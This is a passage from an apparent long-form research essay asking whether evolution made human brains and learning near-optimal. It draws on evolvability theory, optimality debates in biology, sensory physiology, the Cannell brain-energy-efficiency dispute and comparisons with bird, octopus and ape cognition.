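For the human brain, the difference is large. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees perhaps 6 million years ago, or some 250,000 generations. At one bit per generation, everything selection has added since then, including changes to the brain, would fit into about 31 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. That leaves room for only a few adjustments to an ape's brain. At 600 bits per generation, the total could reach 19 megabytes, enough for a serious redesign. Neither figure measures how good the result is, since a genome can hold a lot of information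 about a mediocre design.

### Peaks that a population may never reach

Drift and limited storage slow the search down. Two results from computer science suggest that some searches would fail even with an enormous population and plenty of time.

Leslie Valiant, who founded the modern mathematical theory of learning, asked in *Evolvability* (2009) which behaviours could evolve in a reasonable number of generations. In his model, an ideal function f gives the right action, +1 or −1, for each circumstance x. The organism acts according to a function r, and its performance is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the circumstances it meets. In each generation it produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a limited number of circumstances. A mutant that does noticeably better replaces the parent. If none does, one that performs about equally well replaces it.

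Valiant calls a class of behaviours *evolvable* if this process gets close to perfect performance, from any starting point, in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of inputs then multiplies the time by some fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square the time.

Rules such as "act when A, B and C are all present" are evolvable when every combination of circumstances is equally common, but parity rules are not. For example, the right action might depend on whether an odd number of switches are on in some secret subset of 50. If that subset has 20 switches, an organism that has identified 19 of them does no better than a coin toss, the same as one that has identified none. Because partial solutions bring no benefit, selection can't approach the answer gradually, and there are about 10^15 subsets to try. A learner who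 could look at individual cases would need only about 60, because each case gives an equation and high-school algebra can solve them together. Valiant proved that anything evolvable is also learnable from averages alone, and averages carry almost no information about parity.

Valiant's model assumes a fixed target, fixed circumstances and a lineage without sex. It is also a model of inborn behaviour. A brain, unlike selection, can observe individual cases, so selection might build a learner that can acquire knowledge selection could never have wired in. The result is therefore a better argument against elaborate inborn knowledge than against a good learning rule, although the same evolutionary search had to find that rule too.

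In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev showed that evolved designs may not even be local optima. People who doubt that these designs are the best possible usually grant that they are at least locally optimal. Kaznatcheev pictures every possible genome as a place on a landscape whose height is fitness. The landscape is easy to climb if each mutation helps or harms regardless of the others, but it can become hard to climb when one mutation helps only in the presence of another.

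Some of these landscapes have a single peak that can be reached by a short uphill route, with at most one change per gene. Even so, a population that takes whichever better mutation comes along can follow an uphill route so long that the time to reach the peak grows faster than any polynomial. This result assumes that mutations are rare and spread one at a time. A second result covers more rugged landscapes, where two mutations may each be harmful alone but beneficial together. No evolutionary process of any kind can reliably find even a local peak quickly on these landscapes. That proof relies on a conjecture about the difficulty of certain search problems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

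Both results assume a fixed fitness landscape and concern worst cases. They show that hard landscapes exist, but not that the brain evolved on one. Kaznatcheev treats that as an open empirical question and offers animals whose need to learn greatly reduces their fitness as a possible example. He suggests that at a true peak, selection should have replaced such learning with instincts that reduce fitness less. But a changing environment would also keep learning worthwhile, so the example is only weak evidence of a hard landscape.

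The results are also weaker evidence against near-optimality than they may seem. A population that never reaches a fitness peak can still get close, since the remaining gains may be a long series of tiny ones. In a population of 10,000, fitness gains below 0.00005 would be lost to genetic drift anyway.

### What would count as evidence of good design?

Biologists argued over a broader version of this question for decades. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They said that adaptationists break an animal into separate traits and invent a story about how each one is the best available. If a story fails, adaptationists invent another, and if a trait looks poor, they call it a compromise with some other trait. Gould and Lewontin also said that adaptationists seldom consider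 that a trait may have no purpose.

"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" takes its title from St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, though the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders designed the spaces for them. Reading must be a spandrel in the sense of a by-product, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. People read well with a brain that selection shaped for other things, so good performance at a task doesn't prove that selection worked on that task.

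Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith gave the best reply in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They argued that an optimality model takes it as a working assumption that animals are optimal, and tests hypotheses about the animal's options, what it gains from each, and the constraints it faces. Parker's work on dung flies is an example. A male who mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, with diminishing returns, but loses time he could spend finding another mate. From the measured returns and the average search time, Parker calculated that a male should stop after 41 minutes, while real flies stop after about 36.

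Such a close prediction is impressive because Parker derived it from other measurements and could easily have been wrong. The remaining five-minute gap illustrates Gould and Lewontin's worry. A researcher could perhaps close it by adding the energy the male uses to the model, and so never have to admit that the fly's behavior is less than optimal.

The method works best when the options are few and the researcher fixes them in advance. The fly's options are a range of times in minutes, but the options for human learning would have to include the possible learning rules, and nobody has a list of those. Someone who calls human learning near-optimal because a model fits has usually chosen the alternatives after seeing the result, and Gould and Lewontin were right to criticize this.

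### Why didn't people evolve a better memory?

Bostrom and Sandberg use the idea of optimal design without assuming that it is true. To explain why an improvement has not already evolved, a problem they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*, they treat evolution as a superb engineer and then look for places where the comparison fails. They find three kinds of explanation, which they call changed tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

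Take forgetting. Most people lose the greater part of what they read within weeks. Suppose a company sells a pill that halves the loss.

*Changed tradeoffs* are compromises that made sense under conditions that no longer hold. Keeping memories presumably takes energy, which used to be scarce, and old memories can get in the way of current ones. John Anderson and Lael Schooler found in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) that the longer a word has been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it is to appear in one, and that this likelihood falls along much the same curve as human forgetting. People may forget what they are least likely to need. On the savannah, knowing where the game was last week probably lost its value in a similar way. But a medical student who reads something once in October has to know it in June, and she has plenty to eat, so there is a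 good answer to the challenge when the pill is for her.

*Value discordance* means that people want something other than what selection favoured. A widower may want to remember every conversation he had with his wife, though this would not give him more grandchildren. A soldier may want to forget a battle that fear keeps vivid. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if the only explanation for a missing trait is that it would have lowered fitness, people should find out how it would have done so before taking a drug to gain it. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to remember better and which were also more sensitive to pain.

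*Evolutionary restrictions* apply where a better memory would have helped even our ancestors, but natural selection could not produce it. The later chapter by Bostrom and colleagues divides these restrictions into three kinds. One kind covers things biology cannot build at all, such as a silicon memory chip. Another covers improvements that evolution cannot reach through a series of useful steps. For example, the brain stores memories in the same connections that it uses for thinking, so new learning can disturb old memories. A separate, protected store might work better, but building one could require many changes that are useless until all of them are in place.

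The third restriction is lag. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant with an advantage of 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. They describe the variant as recessive, meaning that it works only in double copies, but the figure fits a variant that already helps in a single copy. A recessive one would need around 10 million generations. Both would spread far too slowly to have adapted people to literacy. In the roughly 200 generations since people began to write, the faster variant would have gone from 0.01% to about 0.012%.

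Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the approach assumes the strong adaptationism that Gould and Lewontin had attacked. Bostrom and colleagues answer that anyone who overrates evolution will merely flag too many interventions as suspect, so a pill that still passes has met a stricter test. This is a fair defence of a safety check, but it also makes failing the check weak evidence of optimal design, because the failure may come from overrating evolution or from not knowing what obstacle evolution faced.

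An engineer who builds a learner from scratch can often give all three answers, because the machine has a different energy budget, serves different goals, and can use materials and coordinated changes that natural selection could not. Those answers explain why evolution might not have produced a better memory, but the engineer still has to try building one to find out whether it is possible and what tradeoffs it would involve.

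## Has any part of the brain been shown to reach a limit?

A few parts of the nervous system come very close to the best performance that physics or statistics allows, and nearly all of them are in the senses. Neuroscientists calculate that limit, then measure how close people or neurons get to it. Parker made the same kind of comparison with dung flies, which came within five minutes of a calculated optimum.

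### Seeing one photon

Light arrives in indivisible units called photons, so no eye can respond to less than one. In the 1940s Selig Hecht and colleagues found that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of about five to seven photons. Rod cells in the retina respond to single photons, but it was hard to tell whether a person could notice one, because ordinary dim lamps emit a random number of photons, and some flashes meant to be a single photon contain two or three.

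Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a light source that creates photons in pairs. When a camera detected one photon of a pair, they knew the other was heading for the eye. Three young men sat in a light-proof chamber for about 40 minutes before testing began. On each trial they heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart, chose which one had come with light, and rated their confidence. The source sent exactly one photon in 2,420 of the 30,767 trials. The men chose correctly in 51.6% of these, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.0545). When they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time. That result is much harder to explain by chance (P = 0.001), although it comes from only about 250 trials.

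Nobody could have scored much higher than 51.6%, because losses in the apparatus and the eye meant that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would score 53%. The men therefore gained roughly half of the possible advantage over guessing, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true share could be almost none or almost all of it.

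Other evidence suggests that the retina discards most single-photon signals. According to *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, one of the two main routes out of the retina removes almost all of them, and estimates of the smallest signal people can detect range from a few rod responses to several tens. This may be good design, because rods also respond occasionally in complete darkness, and a person who saw every such response would keep seeing flashes in the dark.

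The eye is also far from the limit for catching photons. Superconducting detectors register more than 90% of the photons that reach them, though they must be kept within a few degrees of absolute zero.

### Codes that fit the world

In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons convey as much information about natural scenes as their biology allows, an idea called *efficient coding*. It predicts that a neuron with a limited range of responses will use every level equally often, because that conveys the most information. The neuron's response should therefore rise steeply across common contrasts and flatten out across rare ones. Simon Laughlin tested this in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981). He measured contrasts in woodland and beside a lake, calculated the ideal response curve from them, and compared it with recordings from neurons in a fly's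 eye. The two curves matched closely, and the calculation had no free parameters he could adjust to improve the fit.

Other neurons transmit less information than they could, but use energy efficiently. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an experiment on the connection that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger electrical currents there would transmit more information. But currents either larger or smaller than the natural ones transmit less information per unit of energy, so the connection is near-optimal in energy efficiency.

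Even "bits per joule" is open to dispute, because it depends on which activities are assumed to use energy. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* explains that if energy use depends only on the number of spikes, representing an image takes the least energy when many neurons fire slowly. If sending signals between neurons takes far more energy than computing them, it may be better for a few neurons to fire rapidly.

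Most of this work concerns the earliest stages of vision. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) asked whether the same principle could also produce the later stages, which respond to textures and shapes. They trained an 11-layer artificial network on 10,000 unlabelled photographs, with each layer keeping only the main patterns of variation in its input. They showed people a group of images that strongly affected one unit in the last layer, and asked which of two other groups matched it. People chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 68% when the unit came from an untrained network and 96% when it came from a conventional network trained on a million labelled images.

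Passi and colleagues also compared their networks with brain scans. After 1,000 images, a network that learned an efficient code before it saw any labels predicted activity in human visual cortex better than one that learned from labels alone. After 10,000 images, the advantage was gone. This is decent evidence that an efficient code helps when data are scarce. It doesn't show that the later stages of vision are near a limit, because nobody has calculated that limit.

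### A ridge seen and felt

The best-known test of human perception against a calculated optimum is Marc Ernst and Martin Banks's *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002). People judged the height of a virtual ridge that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. Each sense gives a noisy estimate, s. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is a weighted average in which each sense counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, σ²:

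ŝ = w_V s_V + w_T s_T, where w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²) and w_T = 1 − w_V.

The variance of the combined estimate is σ_V²σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²), which is smaller than that of either sense alone.

Suppose someone's estimates have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres by sight and 6 millimetres by touch. The variances are 9 and 36, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If the ridge looks 55 millimetres high and feels 60, the best estimate is 56, with a standard deviation of about 2.7.

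Ernst and Banks measured each sense alone and used the results to predict judgements made with both. As they added noise to the picture, people relied more on touch. Both this shift and people's precision were close to the predictions. The shift is the more impressive result, because combining the senses improves precision only slightly. In the example, someone who ignored touch would have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres instead of 2.7, a difference that takes a great many trials to detect. Even when both senses are equally reliable, combining them reduces the error by only 29%.

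The formula takes the noise in the eyes and fingers as given, so it can be used to test only whether people make the best use of the information from their senses. Young children don't make the best use of it. Monica Gori and colleagues reported in *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information* (2008) that before about age eight, one sense dominates even when it is much less precise than the other.

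### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Much adult behaviour also falls short. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison's *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018) reviews many studies in which people did worse than an ideal observer. People misjudge how confident they should be, combine some cues badly, and often decide too slowly to earn the most they could. They also adjust too little when one answer is more common than the other.

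That last failing can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose a faint signal appears in three-quarters of trials, and a viewer who ignores this fact is right 69% of the time. Leaning towards "yes" by the ideal amount would raise the score to 78%, and leaning by half that amount would still raise it to 76%. A strategy can therefore be far from ideal and still produce near-optimal performance, which makes it easy to report whichever result suits one's argument. Rahnev and Denison would rather drop the question of optimality and have researchers model how people actually decide.

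The reported successes have critics. Most ideal-observer models are Bayesian, which means they combine prior expectations with new evidence according to the rules of probability. The researcher must choose the expectations, the noise and how much each kind of mistake matters. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argued that these choices leave enough freedom to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Bowers and Davis added that simpler rules often predict the same results and that researchers seldom check whether they do.

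The size-weight illusion illustrates their concern. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Since large things usually weigh more, a simple Bayesian model predicts the reverse, so psychologists called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". *The Size-Weight Illusion Is Not Anti-Bayesian After All* (2016), by Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams, accounts for it with a model in which people also infer how dense the objects are. Their model may well be right, but if a theory can accommodate both an illusion and its opposite, fitting one of them is weak evidence for the theory. The objection has less force against Laughlin or Ernst and Banks, who measured their models' inputs before making their predictions.

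Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a different defence in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Thinking takes time and effort, so they compare people with the best procedure that a limited mind could run, which is the procedure h that maximises

expected benefit(h) − expected cost of running h.

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to an initial guess, can be optimal when thinking takes time, even if it would look irrational otherwise. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, a sensible person stops early and stays somewhat biased.

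Used carelessly, resource-rational analysis is open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint, because anyone can call any behaviour optimal by assuming that it had no drawbacks and that every alternative had large ones. The claim becomes testable when researchers measure those drawbacks independently or change them on purpose. In *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the penalties for taking longer and for being wrong. The results could have contradicted the theory, but people adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, as predicted. Passing such a test still shows only that people choose well among the procedures their brains can run, and an engineer may have better ones available.

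### How cheap is a signal?

The limit on energy use seems firmer, because it comes from physics. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or roughly 0.02 electronvolts (eV). At that minimum, a brain running on 10 watts could erase about 3 × 10²¹ bits a second, far more than anyone thinks it needs.

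In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is near-optimal because useful operations need much more energy than the bare minimum. A bit held with only 0.02 eV is useless because noise flips it about half the time, so he allows 0.1 eV for a fairly reliable bit and 1 eV for a very reliable one. He then counts that amount of energy for every nanometre a signal travels, which comes to about 1 watt for roughly a million kilometres of wiring carrying an average of 10 bits a second.

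Synapses, the connections between neurons, add a similar amount. Cannell treats each one as multiplying an incoming signal by a stored strength, with a precision of up to 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. The brain represents these quantities with numbers of ions. A random count of N ions fluctuates by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart takes roughly 256², or about 65,000, ions. Cannell uses 100,000 and gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses. With the wiring, the total is within about a factor of ten of his 10-watt figure for the brain.

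The number of ions needed depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell also cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, and by the same reasoning a 5-bit synapse needs only a sixty-fourth as many ions as an 8-bit one. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but says the most precise ones dominate the average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had claimed that the brain wastes huge amounts of energy, thought the conclusion obviously absurd. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he asked how a synapse could be near the limit when it releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to pump them back. Cannell answered that this would be wasteful for a one-bit operation, but that a synapse also stores its strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and updates it.

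In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a critic writing as DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require multiplication to use large numbers of ions. Digital logic could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, compared with roughly 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate.

Measurements of a synapse's energy use show how much depends on this choice. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that a primate cortical synapse uses roughly 200,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. Each molecule supplies about 0.5 eV. If the synapse operates once every two seconds, as Cannell assumes, each operation uses about 200,000 eV.

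| Minimum for one operation | eV | Synapse uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplication with ions | 6,000 | about 30 times the minimum |
| 5-bit multiplication with ions | 100 | about 2,000 times |
| 8-bit multiplication in ideal digital logic | 0.32 | about 600,000 times |

The wiring estimate has held up less well. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive coasting through space, which moves its data without using energy. Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that chips send signals at about 500 millivolts only because transistors need that much to switch. The wire could carry a readable signal at around 0.7 millivolts. Since the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, the losses could in principle fall by about six orders of magnitude. He doesn't expect chipmakers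 to achieve this soon.

A commenter called spxtr found that a rigid coaxial cable already on sale loses less energy than Cannell's lower bound allows. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation, which gives a loss of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's bound of about 10. The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk on Cannell's view and ended up "much more skeptical".

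Cannell conceded part of this. He said he should have written "limits for conventional computation", and he regretted calling the wiring bound "fundamental". He still defends a tradeoff between size, speed and energy. The coaxial cable somewhat supports his case here, since it is about as thick as a thumb, which is far too thick to wire a brain. He also observes that axons and copper wires on chips lose similar amounts of energy per bit, though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. He takes this as evidence that the tradeoff is a hard one.

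Neuroscientists differ widely on how close neural computation comes to the physical limit on energy efficiency. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, find that a neuron uses 10⁸ times as much energy per bit computed as the physical ideal. Their preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 for long-distance communication. An earlier preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), called the energy use of computation "optimal" once communication is also counted, which applies resource-rational reasoning to a cell. Yet Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had attributed 99.998% of the largest energy uses to communication and concluded that one aspect of neural computation runs close to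 the physical limit.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) goes further and claims that the cortex operates at the Landauer limit. It counts each jump of a proton inside an ion channel as a logical operation, for a total of 1.2 × 10²¹ a second. At Landauer's minimum energy per operation, these would use 3.6 watts, which matches the cortex's total power use in Levy and Calvert's estimate. But nobody has shown that each jump performs a useful step of computation.

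The physicist Jess Riedel takes the opposite view in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), saying that most of the heat-producing activity in a brain, such as cell maintenance, has nothing to do with computation. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, thinks the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that selection has heavily optimised it. He adds in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, so they can't yet state the problem precisely.

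I think a narrower version of Cannell's case survives: a warm, brain-sized computer made of ions and ordinary wires probably couldn't run on much less power. The brain also has one clear advantage over present chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules to add two numbers on a chip and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so it has nothing to fetch.

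### From cheap signals to good learning

Cannell has separate arguments about data and learning rules, but in the prize discussion he also tries to argue from energy that large gains from better software are less likely. He says the process that optimised the brain's hardware also optimised its wiring and learning algorithms over the same period.

One commenter replied that even if every synapse does its job with as little energy as possible, the brain as a whole may still think inefficiently. Engineers can often remove many connections from a large artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and the same might be true of a brain. Cannell answered that one could say this of a graduate student's first experiment on a graphics chip, and that how well a system uses its operations is a question about software. That is a good defence of his energy estimate, but it means he can't infer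 efficient thinking from efficient synapses, because the student's program may be terrible even if the chip is good.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argues that a count of synaptic operations does not guarantee what the whole brain can do. A chip rated at a million operations a second, by contrast, can take any million pairs of numbers and return the results.

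Pressure to save energy can still shape what a network learns. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, artificial networks trained to use less energy learned to predict their input and suppress the predictable part. Energy efficiency and learning efficiency are therefore somewhat connected, but a network that uses little energy to predict its input may have needed an enormous number of examples to learn how.

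The ridge experiment has the same gap. Adults combine sight and touch about as well as the formula allows, but only after a childhood spent handling things. If that skill comes from practice, a better learning rule might have produced it by the age of four, and no measurement of adults' skill could rule that out.

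## What do other species show about the room for improvement?

Nobody has calculated the best possible performance of a whole mind, so researchers can't measure the human mind against that limit as they can an eye. They can compare it with the minds of other species. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that if intelligence rose gradually, civilisation began as soon as some species was just clever enough to start it.

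The dates loosely fit the idea that people are barely adequate for starting a civilisation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or some 12,000 generations. A genetic variant with a 0.1% reproductive advantage needs nearly that long to become common, so selection has had little time to improve people since they first appeared. But even if people are barely adequate in this sense, selection could have perfected their learning architecture in their ancestors long before.

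### A large primate brain

Textbooks used to put the human brain at 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked senior colleagues where these numbers came from, and none could name a source. Her laboratory developed a way to count the cells by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose nuclei, staining the nuclei of neurons and counting samples. The total was 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells.

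Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Among rodents, brain mass rises roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of neurons, so ten times the neurons require a brain over thirty times as heavy. Among primates, mass rises roughly in proportion to N. A rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have only about 12 billion neurons, and a rodent with 86 billion, the human number, would need a brain of nearly 30 kilograms. Humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain their size. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

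The main difference between humans and other apes would then be the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel, in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), estimates 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, by Cannell, uses the scaling result to argue that evolution reached a Pareto-optimal learning architecture long ago and then mostly made it bigger.

The counts are compatible with that but are weak evidence for it. An architecture may stay the same for millions of years because it is the best one, or because so much else depends on it that every small change does harm, which would make it only a local optimum. Neuron counts also reveal very little about learning rules, just as a computer's transistor count doesn't reveal what program it runs.

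It isn't certain that the number of neurons explains ability. An African elephant has 257 billion, three times the human total, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. The human cortex, with 16 billion neurons, therefore has far more than the elephant's. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes a dispute over the pilot whale, whose cortex has over 37 billion neurons by one method and a predicted total of about 3 billion by another. If the higher figure is right, people don't have the most cortical neurons, and something else must account for their abilities.

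One candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted neurons instead of measuring size, and found "no relative expansion" in the number of prefrontal neurons, according to the title of their 2016 paper, which Neuroscience News cites.

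### Smaller, denser, cheaper

Bird brains are arguably more efficient than human brains, at least by weight. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

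Bird neurons also seem to use less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured sugar use in awake pigeons and reported the result in *Avian Neurons Consume Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* (2022). If a bird neuron does as much work as a primate neuron, the bird design is better on both weight and energy, so the human brain isn't on the Pareto frontier.

A bird neuron may do less computation than a mammalian one, though. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* notes that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the mammalian cells with long extensions, and may need more neurons for the same computation. Nobody has measured computation per neuron, so cell counts don't show which design is more efficient. They do show that a denser packing of neurons could evolve and that our ancestors never evolved it. *Bird brains* suggests that birds evolved it because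 flight strictly limits weight.

### How much does repeated invention prove?

Ravens plan ahead and crows make tools, yet birds lack the six-layered neocortex that anatomists once thought such abilities required. Their forebrain neurons form clusters instead. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that these clusters connect to one another much as neocortical neurons do, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, which lived some 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later pointed out that the clusters and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo and argued that they had evolved separately.

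Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, 2025) tested these views by tracing when and where neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result onwards. In the main circuit they examined in chicks, the receiving neurons form first, but in mice other neurons form before them. The signal-passing neurons also come from different embryonic regions in chicks and mice and develop into different types. They conclude that similar circuits evolved separately.

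This is a reason to think the circuit is a good design. Suppose ten designs would work equally well and a lineage is equally likely to hit on any of them. Two lineages would then share a design by luck one time in ten. If one design is much better than the rest and selection reliably finds it, they would match nearly every time. A match therefore favours the idea of a superior design by about ten to one.

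Shared ancestry makes the match weaker evidence of a superior design. If the common ancestor's body made only two of the ten designs reachable, luck would produce a match half the time, and the odds in favour of a superior design would fall to two to one. Birds and mammals did inherit much in common. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons are strikingly similar in chicks and mice, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes another study, which found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for a superior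 design, because birds and bats both evolved their wings from the same inherited forelimb.

Octopuses are a better test. Their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a worm. They open jars, solve puzzles and escape from aquariums with a nervous system very different from ours, with most of its neurons in the arms. Binyamin Hochner and colleagues reported in *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain Manifests a Vertebrate-Like Long-Term Potentiation* (2003) that connections in a learning area of the octopus brain grow stronger after heavy use, as they do in the mammalian hippocampus, although the octopus doesn't rely on the same receptor. This suggests that strengthening used connections is useful, but many different learning rules do that.

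Octopuses and crows inherited neurons from a flatworm-like common ancestor. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman thinks their intelligence may have been fairly easy to evolve from that ancestor. He also suggests that the ancestor's nervous system may have happened to be unusually easy to extend, and that we would not be here to ask about it otherwise. In that case, all the clever animals would owe their intelligence partly to the same lucky start.

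Independent invention is also weaker evidence of an optimal design than it seems, because it identifies only the best design that evolution can reach. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flapping wings, and none evolved the propellers or jet engines that engineers used to build airliners. Besides, evolution has repeatedly produced minds at about the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, but it has only once produced minds that can learn calculus.

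Niklas Kempynck, who led the DNA study, told Quanta Magazine that "we are not this optimal solution to intelligence." His results are good evidence that we are not the *only* solution, but they don't show that people fall short of the Pareto frontier, because birds and people could both be on it.

### Toddlers, apes and ravens

Comparing animals' abilities is more direct than comparing their cells. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward, judging quantities or choosing a tool, children and chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or using a pointing finger as a clue, children scored 74% and the apes 33 to 36%.

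The toddlers were no better than the apes at dealing with objects, even though their brains were already much larger than a chimpanzee's. This counts against the idea that people are simply better at learning everything, but many of the apes were adults. The apes also had to take their social cues from a human, which put them at a disadvantage.

The tasks may not be very sensitive either. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite having far fewer neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that hand-raised ravens also scored similarly to apes, except on spatial tasks. Either brain size matters much less than the neuron counts suggest, or the tasks are too easy to show the benefits of a larger brain.

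In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa seemed to find a task at which an ape beats people. Five numerals appeared on a screen before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath, from lowest to highest. When the numerals were visible for only a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%.

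But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students hadn't. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task and reported in 2009 that they matched him. Two people are enough, because the question was whether a human brain can do it at all. Ayumu was also exceptional among chimpanzees, as his own mother did worse. Chickadees may be a better example of an animal outdoing people, since they keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds with a brain that weighs less than a gram. Selection can evidently produce a remarkable memory for places in animals that starve without one.

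### What the individual learns from everyone else

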